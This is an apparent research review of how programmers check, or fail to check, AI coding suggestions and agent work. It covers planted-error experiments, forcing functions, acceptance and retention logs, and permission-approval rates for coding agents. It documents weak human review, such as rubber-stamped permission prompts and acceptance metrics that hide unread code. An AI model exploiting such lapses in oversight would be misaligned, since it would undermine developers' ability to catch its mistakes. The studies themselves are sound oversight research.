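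The comparison has a built-in bias towards finding more scrutiny in pairs. Partners have to discuss their doubts out loud, while someone working alone can think a line over and accept it in silence, even if a researcher has asked them to keep talking. The version of Copilot in the experiment also had no convenient way to answer questions, so students couldn't simply ask it about a line as they could ask a partner. One person classified the episodes, and four others checked a random sample. Because an episode can cover several suggestions or none, the results don't give the share of acceptances that went unreviewed.

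### Overseeing an agent

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers using Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that copies data between spreadsheets. One had worked for less than a year and another for more than ten. All four paid close attention at the start, while making sense of the task, and most read back through the conversation when Cline presented its plan. Their attention dropped once Cline began writing and running code. Two looked around the room until it needed them, and one said "I'm not reading all of that" about the text it produced.

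At the end, the four participants checked the spreadsheet and mostly ignored the script. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did. Checking the spreadsheet was still a form of scrutiny, and one engineer who found inconsistencies in it kept sending Cline clearer instructions until the result was right. This kind of check catches a wrong total but not a script that would fail on next month's file. Because the study had only four participants and one small task, it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

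### Why observers disagree

Welter and colleagues saw people trusting code they hadn't checked, while Barke and colleagues saw many of their participants reading code, running it and looking things up. The programmers who labelled their own Copilot sessions in 2022 fall somewhere in between. When they put off checking a suggestion until after accepting it, they started verifying it immediately just over half the time.

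Differences between tasks explain some of this, but the evidence is mixed. According to Barke and colleagues, unfamiliar libraries push people into exploration, where they check more. Yet most of the Saarland students with Copilot had never used the database library, and they often accepted Copilot's suggestions on trust. Perhaps unfamiliarity makes people more willing to check code but worse at judging it by reading, so that someone without documentation to hand or an easy way to test the code may give up and trust it.

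Inexperience is another possible explanation, since the Saarland participants were students. But one of the engineers who skipped Cline's script had over ten years in the job, and in *Grounded Copilot* the language experts spent the most time in acceleration, where checks are quickest. None of these researchers compared how novices and experts checked the same suggestions.

I think the methods account for most of the disagreement.

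Suppose a programmer glances at a suggestion, presses Tab, says "Fine with me" and runs the program to see whether it works. Welter and colleagues would record that the episode ended in trust, and Barke and colleagues would record that the programmer validated the code by running it. Eye tracking would show very little reading, and the programmer would remember almost nothing about the code on a quiz like the one Catalan and colleagues gave.

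On this reading, programmers often read little before accepting and do much of their checking afterwards, by looking at what the code does.

Gaze recordings could show how often people accept a suggestion without reading it. Researchers would need to match the recordings to individual acceptances and count the Tab presses with no prior fixation on the suggestion. Al Madi's software could already locate ghost text on the screen, but the paper compares whole sessions, and none of the other gaze studies reports that count either.

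## Experiments with planted errors

Recordings and eye trackers show what programmers do around the time they accept a suggestion, but researchers still have to judge whether that behaviour counts as checking. They can avoid much of that judgement by planting an error and seeing whether participants catch it. Because the researchers know the code is wrong, they can tell whether an acceptance was justified, which they can't do from a log alone.

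Suppose an assistant suggests `return sum(values) / (len(values) - 1)` for the average of a list. For 2, 4 and 6, this line returns 6 instead of 4. A programmer who reads the line carefully or runs it on those numbers will see that something is wrong. If they accept the line and leave it unchanged, they either didn't check it or missed the error. If the suggestion had been correct, accepting it wouldn't show whether they had checked it.

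When a programmer accepts a planted error, the experiment can't show whether they skipped the check or checked and missed the error. If programmers accept 40% of planted errors, they may have accepted that 40% unread and caught every error in the rest, or they may have read every suggestion and overlooked the mistake in 40%. The result therefore shows only that at most 40% of the wrong suggestions were accepted unread. Rejections are ambiguous too, because a programmer who keeps typing without reading a wrong suggestion is counted as having caught the error. For this reason, the same people also need to see correct code. Someone who accepts 60% of both correct and wrong suggestions isn't telling them apart, whereas someone who accepts 60% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones is.

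The result also depends on when the researchers check for the error. If they record the Tab press, they count deferred verification as a failure, even when the programmer finds the mistake a minute later. Inspecting the finished program avoids this because it includes any corrections made after the suggestion was accepted.

### A coding agent that was sometimes wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues inspected the finished program. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each worked through six short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote one function per task. Six participants rated their own Python as beginner, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. The agent put its code straight into the file, where participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent about it. Before handing in a function, they had to run hidden automated tests, and the code had to pass.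 The researchers warned them that these tests covered only basic functionality.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. The remaining two had a silent error: the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants did one task of each type, saw how their solutions had fared, and then did three more with the types in the same order.

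The agent's edits needed no approval, so handing in the function is the closest equivalent to accepting a suggestion. Nothing on the screen revealed the silent errors, so participants had to decide for themselves when a function was finished. Of the 71 silent-error tasks with results, participants fixed the error in 28 (39%) and handed in faulty code in the other 43.

### Finding the missing refund

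One task, called Billing, was to write a function that calculates how much each club member owes. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't affect it. The agent's version treated refunds like cancelled charges, so it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

The table shows how three tests of that function would turn out. The amounts are invented for illustration.

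| Entries for one member | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved 40, approved 25 | 65 | 65 |
| Approved 40, cancelled 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved 40, refund 40 | 0 | 40 |

A participant might first rerun the example that came with the task or ask the agent to check its work, but neither would necessarily expose the error. They might then think about the requirements and test a cancelled charge, as in the second row. That test is sensible, but the agent handled cancellations correctly, so the result looks fine. Only a test with a refund gives a wrong total.

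Even then, the participant has to work out that the answer should be 0 to notice that 40 is wrong. Then they have to change the code so that it subtracts refunds, and run the test again. They could also skip the tests and find the error by reading the few lines that deal with refunds.

Nine of the 12 people who got this version of Billing fixed it, the best result for any task. The worst result was for a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. The agent had written `<=` instead of `<`, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 became one class. One person in 12 fixed that. The overall figure of 39% is an average over six mistakes, and a different set could have produced a much higher or lower number.

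### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond running the compulsory tests. The researchers went through the messages, test runs and edits in each task to see how far the checking got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Checked in general ways, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested a requirement, but not the one the agent had broken | 5 |
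| Produced a result that exposed the error, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the error, and this led to 26 of the 28 fixes. The other two fixes happened without a test aimed at the error. The 34 tasks in the first three rows (48% of the total) received no scrutiny beyond checks that couldn't reveal the error. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the researchers could classify only what they observed, and a participant could have silently read the faulty line and missed the problem.

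Most of the people behind that 48% were actively working on the task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a careless user clicking through. One participant told the interviewer that they had run the test cases and the compulsory tests and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another pasted in the instructions and asked the agent to handle the edge cases, and a third had the agent write tests and then ran them. All of this could easily pass for verification, but tests written by an agent may repeat its mistakes.

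The successful participants tended to look for cases the available evidence didn't cover. One noticed that the example supplied with a task never mixed upper and lower case, although the requirements said that case shouldn't matter. They tried a mixed-case input, and the function failed.

### Confidence, time and experience

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. Of the 43 tasks they submitted with the silent error unresolved, 34 (79%) got a 4 or a 5. Average confidence was only a little higher when they had fixed the error (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Participants were also about as confident on the class-merging task (4.08), which one in 12 got right, as on the tasks overall (4.13). Asking users "are you sure?" each time they accept a suggestion would probably get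 many yeses and reveal little about whether the code is correct.

Participants had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they fixed the silent error and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since people who generally rated themselves high didn't check more than people who rated themselves low.

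By subtraction, six participants fixed both of their silent errors and 14 fixed neither. The 16 who fixed only one were the largest group, and they were careful only some of the time, so a company couldn't clean up its acceptance data just by identifying and dropping careless users.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This is the clearest behavioural difference in the experiment, but part of it comes from the extra work of repairing the code. Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they caught the error (62% against 43%), which fits with people stopping to read and think. Keystroke rates and mouse movement didn't distinguish the two groups of tasks, and gaze didn't do so reliably. Participants overall made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed the error, but the 16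 who fixed one error and missed another made more on the task where they fixed it.

Programmers with more Python skill resolved more of their silent errors, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. The beginner and advanced groups are small, with beginners resolving about two errors out of 12 and advanced programmers about eight out of 14. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at catching an agent's mistakes, which suggests that practice at delegating doesn't by itself teach people to check.

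### Suspicion, and how long it lasts

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They did some extra checking in a similar share of tasks in both rounds (about 92% and 91%), but their checks got better. They recognised the error in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second, and the increase remains after adjusting for differences between tasks.

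Between the rounds, participants saw which of their first three solutions were faulty. One participant, who had been sure all three were right, concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Feedback on real mistakes therefore seems to help, though some of the improvement could also come from practice with the tool. Confidence on silent-error tasks barely changed, averaging 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

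A visible failure might have a similar effect for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had failed the tests, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and the difference remains after adjusting for task difficulty. But the 9% comes from only six people, so a couple of unusually careless participants could have produced it.

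Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole session, participants did about as well on silent errors that came after a visible failure in the same round (40%) as on those that came before one (39%). That comparison is hard to interpret, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure. If the effect is real, two acceptances in a log, made by the same person a few minutes apart, could reflect very different amounts of checking, depending on whether the assistant had just visibly failed.

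### Wrong suggestions as attention checks

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted errors in inline suggestions and recorded what students did when they accepted one. They built Clover, a VS Code extension that uses Google's Gemini 3 to suggest one line of code at a time, and tried it on 55 students in an introductory Java course at Temple University. The students had an hour for the rainfall problem, a common exercise in research on teaching programming.

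Clover occasionally showed students a deliberately wrong line, which the researchers call an attention check. For example, a student building a counter might see `count--`, which subtracts one, instead of `count++`, which adds one. Students passed the check by rejecting the line and failed by accepting it. The researchers did not tell students about the checks beforehand, since a warning would have made them more careful.

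The researchers defined acceptance more strictly than an ordinary log does. A student accepted a line by pressing Tab and not changing it immediately, or by typing it out in full. Pressing Tab and then immediately editing the line counted as a rejection, so a student who took `count--` and immediately corrected it to `count++` passed the check. On average, students pressed Tab and left the line as it was 17.1 times, and pressed Tab and immediately edited the line 17.7 times. A log would typically record both as acceptances, but about half of these Tab presses were rejections under the researchers' definition.

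The paper shows the spread of failure rates between students in a box plot, but doesn't give the overall share of wrong lines they accepted. That share would be the best figure to compare with the 61% of silent errors that went unresolved with the agent.

In the paper, students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab tended to fail a larger share of the attention checks. The correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. No other behaviour in the study predicted failure nearly as well.

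This correlation is less surprising than it sounds. If students pressed Tab at some habitual rate without checking whether each line was right, one who accepted 70% of all suggestions would accept about 70% of the wrong ones, and one who accepted 20% would accept about 20%, so the two rates would be closely correlated. If students judged every line well, they would accept hardly any wrong ones whatever their overall rate, and there would be little variation to correlate. The high correlation suggests that many students were closer to the habitual pattern. It would be more convincing alongside each student's acceptance rate for the correct lines only. A student could also have a high acceptance rate because most of the suggestions they saw were good, but that would give them no reason to fail more checks.

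Time spent looking at a suggestion was a much weaker guide. Students took 12.2 seconds on average, and those who waited longer before acting failed somewhat fewer checks (a correlation of −0.26). Hutchison and colleagues interpret this cautiously, partly because an expert can reject a bad line in a second. Their results also show that the finished programs of students who paused longer passed slightly fewer tests, but they describe this relationship as slightly positive in their discussion.

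Students who acted quickly on suggestions ran their code more often, and those who ran it more often failed more attention checks but also tended to pass more of the final tests. The relationships with final tests are weak, but they are what one would expect if some students accepted suggestions first and relied on running the program to find mistakes. Failing attention checks was only weakly linked to a worse finished program (−0.17). Students may often have noticed a planted line later and removed it, although the study didn't follow individual lines after acceptance.

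### Paying attention and still missing the error

Neither experiment separates the planted errors people missed because they didn't review the code from those they missed despite reviewing it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) comes closer to doing so, because reviewing was its participants' only task.

An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a stated condition is false. Programmers use assertions to test whether a function's result is right, and researchers have proposed that people could review a model's assertions instead of all of its code. The experiment involved 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion written by an older OpenAI model, and had to decide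 whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions were wrong. The researchers discarded answers given in under 20 seconds.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion for it was:

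`assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

The assertion appears to require the sorted common elements, each appearing once, but it keeps every copy of a shared value from the first list. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion expects two and stops the program. For this function, 92% of participants approved the correct assertion, and 10% spotted that this one was wrong.

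Participants took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 when they missed it. They had no code to fix, so repairs can't explain the difference, though they could explain part of it with the agent. The researchers also had ten more programmers think aloud while judging assertions. Most compared each part of the assertion with the description, which works well when a part is missing but badly when every part is present and one doesn't do what it seems to. When people relied on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

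Plain-English comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions made people less accurate than comments that matched it exactly. They also made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99). Coding agents usually hand over their work with a summary, which can similarly make reviewers feel better informed without helping them find mistakes.

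Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or Python expertise helped, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues found a link with Python skill. Differences between the tasks may explain this disagreement. Catching a silent error in the agent's work involved inventing tests, which programmers learn with practice, but few people have had much practice at finding flaws in a dense line of logic.

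Even with two minutes per line, far more than most suggestions get in ordinary work, people approved half of the wrong ones. So acceptance after careful review can still be weak evidence that the code is right, at least when the logic is tricky.

### From the laboratory to ordinary work

All three experiments used short exercises, and nothing depended on the result. One participant working with the agent did not feel the need to put in much effort because the tasks "felt low stakes." All participants in the Clover experiment were students whose course instructor normally banned AI tools, so some had probably had little practice with them. These conditions would tend to make people catch fewer errors than professionals do at work.

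Other conditions have the opposite effect. The participants working with the agent wore eye-tracking glasses, knew that the compulsory tests were incomplete, and had the full requirements in writing. At work, nobody is watching, and a programmer often has only a vague idea of what a function should do in unusual cases.

The biggest difference between these experiments and everyday use is probably how often the code was wrong. The agent's code was faulty in four tasks out of six, and half of the assertions were wrong. Current assistants do much better on small, well-described functions, and people adjust their checking to the error rate they have experienced. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said of a system that had been doing well, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If that is typical, people would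 catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use, because they would rarely have a recent failure in mind.

Approval is also weaker evidence that code is correct when errors are rare. Suppose people approve 73.9% of correct code and 51% of wrong code, as they did with the assertions. If half of the code is wrong, 59% of what they approve is correct, compared with 50% before review. If one piece in ten is wrong, 93% of what they approve is correct, compared with 90% before review, and only about 17% of the code they reject is wrong. These rates come from one difficult kind of judgement, and most code is easier to check than a dense assertion, but the example shows why a high success rate among accepted suggestions isn't evidence of careful review.

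Planted errors also differ from natural ones. Researchers have to choose mistakes that are neither obvious nor impossible to find, and they can misjudge the difficulty, as the range from 8% to 75% in the agent experiment shows. A real model may also make clusters of related mistakes, such as misreading the same requirement in several places, which a single planted line doesn't imitate. These experiments are good evidence that people can be active, confident and wrong at the same time, but they can't measure what share of suggestions accepted in everyday work went unexamined. To measure that for its own product, a developer would have to plant errors in its users' sessions. The results could also help correct a training reward, but the developer would be knowingly giving customers bad code.

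### Making people stop and check

If people accept suggestions too readily, a tool could make accepting harder. Psychologists call such a device a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts a quick, habitual judgement so that the person has to think. Checklists in aviation and the "diagnostic time-out" in medicine are older examples. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance on an AI's advice but didn't remove it, while explanations of the advice had failed to reduce it. People found the tools with forcing functions less pleasant to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on writing assistants, notes that in earlier research, too, the designs that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

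The simplest way to add friction to inline suggestions is to disable the Tab key, so that users have to type out any suggestion they want. In a trial with 38 software engineering students, half used ordinary Copilot for 25 minutes. The other half used a version that made them type out suggestions, highlighted code they had pasted from the chat, and added short AI comments on their code. The groups didn't differ significantly in mental effort, confidence, frustration or progress. Students with the added friction started an average of 4.3 tasks, compared with 5.3 for the others, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of 19. The finished code ran for 12 of the 19 students with friction and 13 of the 19 without.

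In interviews afterwards, some students said that typing a suggestion out made them think about it, and about as many found it frustrating. Many hadn't noticed the highlighting or the comments at all, and several had felt rushed, although they knew they didn't have to finish. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show whether the students who typed their suggestions out caught more mistakes. In the Clover experiment, students who typed out more of their suggestions failed fewer attention checks, but students who choose to type may be more careful anyway.

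*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of getting students to engage with the code against a version that only displayed the code and an explanation. The 82 students, all on a data structures course and split into groups of 10 or 11, did four exercises with the AI and then two similar ones without it. One technique had students type over the generated code, another had them put its shuffled lines in order, and another had them predict the values of variables as the code ran. In Lead-and-Reveal, the AI asked what the next step of the solution should be and revealed each line only after the student had answered.

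Students who had used Lead-and-Reveal averaged 58.3 on the exercises without AI, compared with 31.5 for those who had just been given the code, but with groups this small the difference wasn't statistically significant. The advantage didn't reappear in a second experiment, in which 42 students tried improved versions of the two most promising techniques as well as the plain display. Lead-and-Reveal scored lowest, at 55.0, compared with 57.6 for the plain display and 64.3 for the technique of predicting variables, and again none of the differences was significant.

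The effect on time was much clearer. In the second experiment, students took 1.82 times as long with Lead-and-Reveal as with the plain display, and 2.66 times as long when they had to predict variables. Lead-and-Reveal did give students a slightly better idea of their own ability. Their confidence that they could write similar code by themselves had a correlation of 0.26 with how well they then did, against 0.16 for the plain display. The researchers present this as the technique's main success. The improvement is modest, since both correlations are low and not far apart, but it addresses the right problem, given how confident people are when they have missed errors.

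One of the seven techniques, Verify-and-Review, created friction by having the AI insert three or four mistakes into its own code, which the student had to find and fix before using it. One student said this got them thinking about the kinds of mistakes that might occur. Others were confused by the planted errors or relied on the hints, which eventually revealed the correction. Students rated their frustration with the technique at 72.7 out of 100, compared with 46.7 for the plain display. Apart from the planted errors, Kazemitabaar and colleagues used only correct code, so their results don't show whether friction helps people catch an assistant's real errors.

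Showing several suggestions is a gentler way to slow people down, since they have to compare the options before choosing one. *Scaffolding Autocomplete* (Prather, MacNeil and colleagues, 2026) found that students performed better when the tool showed a single suggestion, but 68% preferred seeing several because it made them slow down and think. People's impression that a tool makes them more careful is evidently not a reliable guide to how well they work with it.

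*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming* comes closer to testing whether people catch errors. In this 2026 experiment with novices, one group had to explain the AI's code before applying it, and participants later had to repair a program containing a planted logic error. In the group that had to explain the code, 72% at first found the requirement annoying or an obstacle. Among those who later fixed the error, 64% said the requirement was the only reason they had known where to look. One said they had been about to "just click 'Apply' and move on".

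That 64% leaves out everyone who explained the code but still couldn't fix it, and it relies on people's own accounts of why they succeeded. At least one participant met the requirement with a circular explanation, then ran out of time on the repair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns of the same problem with professional reviewers, who may learn to enter meaningless text to get past a forcing function. The log would then show an acceptance with a written justification, which would look better supported than a bare Tab press even though nobody had checked the code.

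## Usage logs from deployed tools

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from sessions that researchers arranged, usually with fewer than a hundred people and a task that had no use outside the study. The companies that run coding assistants have records of ordinary work on a much larger scale. For example, Red Hat and IBM built Ansible Lightspeed, an assistant for a language that system administrators use to configure computers automatically. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) analysed 13 months of its logs, which include 62,099 suggestions to the 3,910 people who came back after their first day. Lightspeed received an average of 1,065 requests on Tuesdays and 241 on Saturdays, so many of its users were probably at work.

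Usage logs don't record whether developers read a suggestion or whether it was wrong, so researchers have to infer scrutiny from indirect evidence, such as what predicts acceptance and what happens to the code afterwards.

### What predicts an acceptance

If programmers judged each suggestion on its merits, facts about the code should best predict which ones they accept. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for predictors in logs from a large technology company whose assistant shows ghost text in the editor. Their data covered about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. They calculated several dozen measures for each suggestion, some describing the developer's or project's previous week and the rest describing the suggestion and the moment it appeared. They then tested whether accepted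 and rejected suggestions differed on each measure by more than chance, and by enough to matter.

None of the measures of the suggestion itself passed. The recent record of the developer and the project mattered most, along with the version of the editor. The researchers then trained a small neural network on 12 measures, none of which describes the suggestion the developer is about to see. It correctly predicted 97.3% of the decisions in the most recent fifth of the logs. The paper's error rates imply that developers accepted only about one in ten of those suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. But on a test with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the network was still right 92.2% of the time.

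Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter for a VS Code assistant that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion before the model generates it. The filter uses only the programmer's activity in the editor, such as how fast they type, how often they pause and which commands they use. If the predicted chance of acceptance is below 10%, the assistant doesn't ask the model for a suggestion. The team trained the filter on 2,318 suggestions, of which programmers had accepted 426.

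The table lists the main predictors in both studies.

| Study | Measure | Acceptance is more likely when it is | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 logs | Developer's acceptance rate in the past week | Higher | The person |
| 2026 logs | Average time between the developer's suggestions | Longer | The person and the tool's timing |
| 2026 logs | Project's acceptance rate in the past week | Higher | The team and its code |
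| 2026 logs | Average amount of code above the cursor in the project | Smaller | The project |
| 2026 logs | Editor version | Older | The model behind the tool |
| 2026 logs | Length of the suggestion, or its similarity to the code above | No clear difference | The suggestion |
| 2025 filter | Recent acceptance rate | Higher | The person |
| 2025 filter | Typing | Slower, with more pauses | The person's state |
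| 2025 filter | Use of help and automatic fixes | Rarer | The person's state |

The editor version was the most useful predictor in the 2026 logs. Removing it lowered the network's accuracy on the equal-numbers test by 9.6 points, compared with 3.9 points for removing the developer's acceptance rate. Jiang and colleagues treat the editor version as a stand-in for the model version, which the company kept confidential. The company's explanation is that newer editors came with newer libraries that the model handled less well, so its suggestions got worse. If that's right, the editor version does reflect the quality of the code, but only the average quality of suggestions in one period. It could also identify particular developers, for example if a sceptical team upgraded first.

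Developers with a high past acceptance rate may accept suggestions out of habit, or the assistant may be good at their kind of work, in which case accepting often is the right thing to do. Jiang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that satisfied users come to trust the tool and keep using it. Hutchison and colleagues' experiment is a reason to take habit seriously too, since the students who accepted more suggestions also tended to accept more of the deliberately wrong ones. Logs can't show which explanation is right because they don't identify the wrong suggestions.

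Length and similarity to nearby text are crude measures, so these results don't mean that programmers ignore the code. Jiang and colleagues argue that the most important factor is whether the suggestion matches what the developer intended to write, which no log contains. *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, a study by Google researchers, reports that developers accepted more suggestions when they were of higher quality, and fewer when they were long or appeared in a test file. Familiarity with AI suggestions and expertise in the language also raised acceptance. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a survey of research on trust in these models, reports that developers were more likely to accept suggestions of several lines when making a large change than when making a small one. One hypothesis is that someone making a small change already knows exactly what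 they want to write.

### Raising the acceptance rate without changing the model

Al Awad and colleagues' filter helps show how much acceptance depends on timing, because it changed when suggestions appeared without changing the model. Before the team switched it on, programmers accepted 18.4% of 2,319 suggestions. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and programmers accepted 34.2% of the remaining 1,422 suggestions.

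The filter can't explain all of that increase. At the old rate, programmers would have accepted about 403 of the 2,190 suggestions. If the filter had blocked only suggestions they would have rejected, they would have accepted the same 403 out of 1,422, or about 28%, but they accepted 486. So withholding suggestions could account for roughly ten of the 15.8 points, and the other six must have another cause. People may have come to like a tool that interrupted them less, grown used to it, or moved on to easier work. The data can't separate these explanations because the team compared two periods instead of randomly assigning people, and only nine people used the assistant regularly.

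The ten points still show that acceptance rates partly depend on the programmer's situation. A company comparing two models by acceptance rate could pick the worse one if the better one's suggestions appeared while people were typing quickly. The logging by Al Awad and colleagues adds to the problem because it counted any suggestion ignored for 30 seconds as rejected, even if the programmer never looked at it.

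### Strong acceptance

Logs can also show what programmers do with code after accepting it. This is fairly easy to study in Ansible Lightspeed because its suggestions are self-contained. The user types a short description of a task, such as installing a program on a server, and presses Enter to get a suggestion of about six lines, shown in grey. Sahoo and colleagues compared each accepted suggestion with what the user eventually kept.

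A study of an Ansible coding assistant found the ordinary acceptance rate misleading and proposed a stricter measure called strong acceptance. A suggestion counts as strongly accepted if the user accepts it, doesn't delete it, changes less than half of it, and doesn't change its critical parts. In Ansible, the critical part is the module name, which determines what kind of action the code performs. Users initially accepted 65.92% of suggestions, but the strong acceptance rate was 49.08%.

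The table shows what happened to the 40,938 suggestions that users first accepted.

| After acceptance, the user | Suggestions | Share | Strong acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | 24,811 | 60.6% | Yes |
| Changed less than half, but not the module name | 5,672 | 13.9% | Yes |
| Changed less than half, including the module name | 306 | 0.7% | No |
| Changed half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% | No |
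| Deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% | No |

About one acceptance in four did not count as strong, mostly because the user deleted the code. Sahoo and colleagues can't tell why people deleted so much, but they offer two explanations. Some users may have found several lines of grey text hard to read, so they accepted the suggestion, read it properly and then removed it. That would be deferred verification, with the user rejecting the suggestion by deleting it. Others may have been trying out different task descriptions and discarding the results.

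The stricter rule also discards some code that users were happy with. In 346 of the 1,710 cases where users changed the module name, they shortened the full name that Lightspeed always writes, such as `ansible.builtin.debug`, to `debug`, which refers to the same module. In another 336 cases, they chose a different module that does much the same job. It would be wrong to count all of these as failures when judging whether code is correct, though it might be reasonable when learning users' preferences.

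Sahoo and colleagues compare Lightspeed's acceptance rates with those of more general tools, such as 22% for Meta's internal assistant and 23% to 31% for GitHub Copilot, depending on the language. They attribute Lightspeed's higher rates to its focus on a single language. The rates are probably also higher because a Lightspeed user has just described what they want and is waiting for an answer, while Copilot's ghost text can appear whenever a programmer pauses.

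*Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often changed their minds about trusting a suggestion, "keeping only 52% of original suggestions". The researchers surveyed 29 developers and observed ten, so this figure doesn't come from logs, though it is sometimes read as showing how much suggested code survives. "Original suggestions" could mean either the ones developers accepted at first or all the ones they were offered. The comparable Lightspeed figure is about 74% in the first case (the share of accepted suggestions that passed the strong test) and 49% in the second. Ten people are too few for either comparison to be strong evidence.

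### Unread code stays in the file too

Strong acceptance is one way to measure retention. Others count how many accepted characters remain after a set time, and GitHub has made retained characters a target for Copilot's models. These measures are better than counting Tab presses because they exclude many suggestions that people accepted as drafts or soon regretted.

Retention measures can't filter out unread code that works, however. Programmers mostly change code because they read it and disliked it, or because it failed when they ran it. The unread averaging line would count as retained after ten minutes, and probably after ten weeks, as long as nobody supplied an empty list.

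A retention filter may even increase the proportion of unread code in the data. Suppose programmers accept 1,000 suggestions, read 700 of them before or after accepting, and never read the other 300. Suppose they later delete or rewrite 30% of the ones they read, including all the drafts, but only 10% of the unread ones, when a failure forces them to look. The filter then drops 210 read suggestions and 30 unread ones, or 24% of the total, which is close to the share that dropped out at Lightspeed. Of the 760 left, 270 are unread, so the unread share rises from 30% to about 36%.

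The 1,000 suggestions are hypothetical, and the result would reverse if unread code failed so often that people deleted it more than the code they had read. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers were more likely to edit suggestions they had put off checking, but the programmers checked about half of those immediately after accepting them. People have fewer reasons to change code that nobody ever checks.

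A longer time window would catch more errors, but also more changes unrelated to quality. For example, a team may drop a feature and delete code that worked. A coding agent may also rewrite its earlier work while carrying out the next request, so code can disappear without anybody having judged it.

Code review may not catch code that a developer accepted without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written partly by AI were merged faster than purely human ones and received fewer comments and reviews. Some of those changes may have been simpler and needed less discussion. But a developer who treats a merged change as proof that several people looked at the code could easily be wrong.

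### Approving an agent's commands

Logs from coding agents record users' decisions about actions as well as code. In Claude Code's logs, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. If the company measured both rates the same way, refusals fell from 7% to 3% in under five months. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer commands that people didn't want.

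Many users have given the agent standing permission to run certain commands without asking. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed programs such as Python to run anything, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Sixty-two percent had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

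When Claude Code requests permission to run the tests with Python, a user who clicks "don't ask again" grants a standing permission for every Python command that follows, after reviewing at most one. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve out of fatigue.

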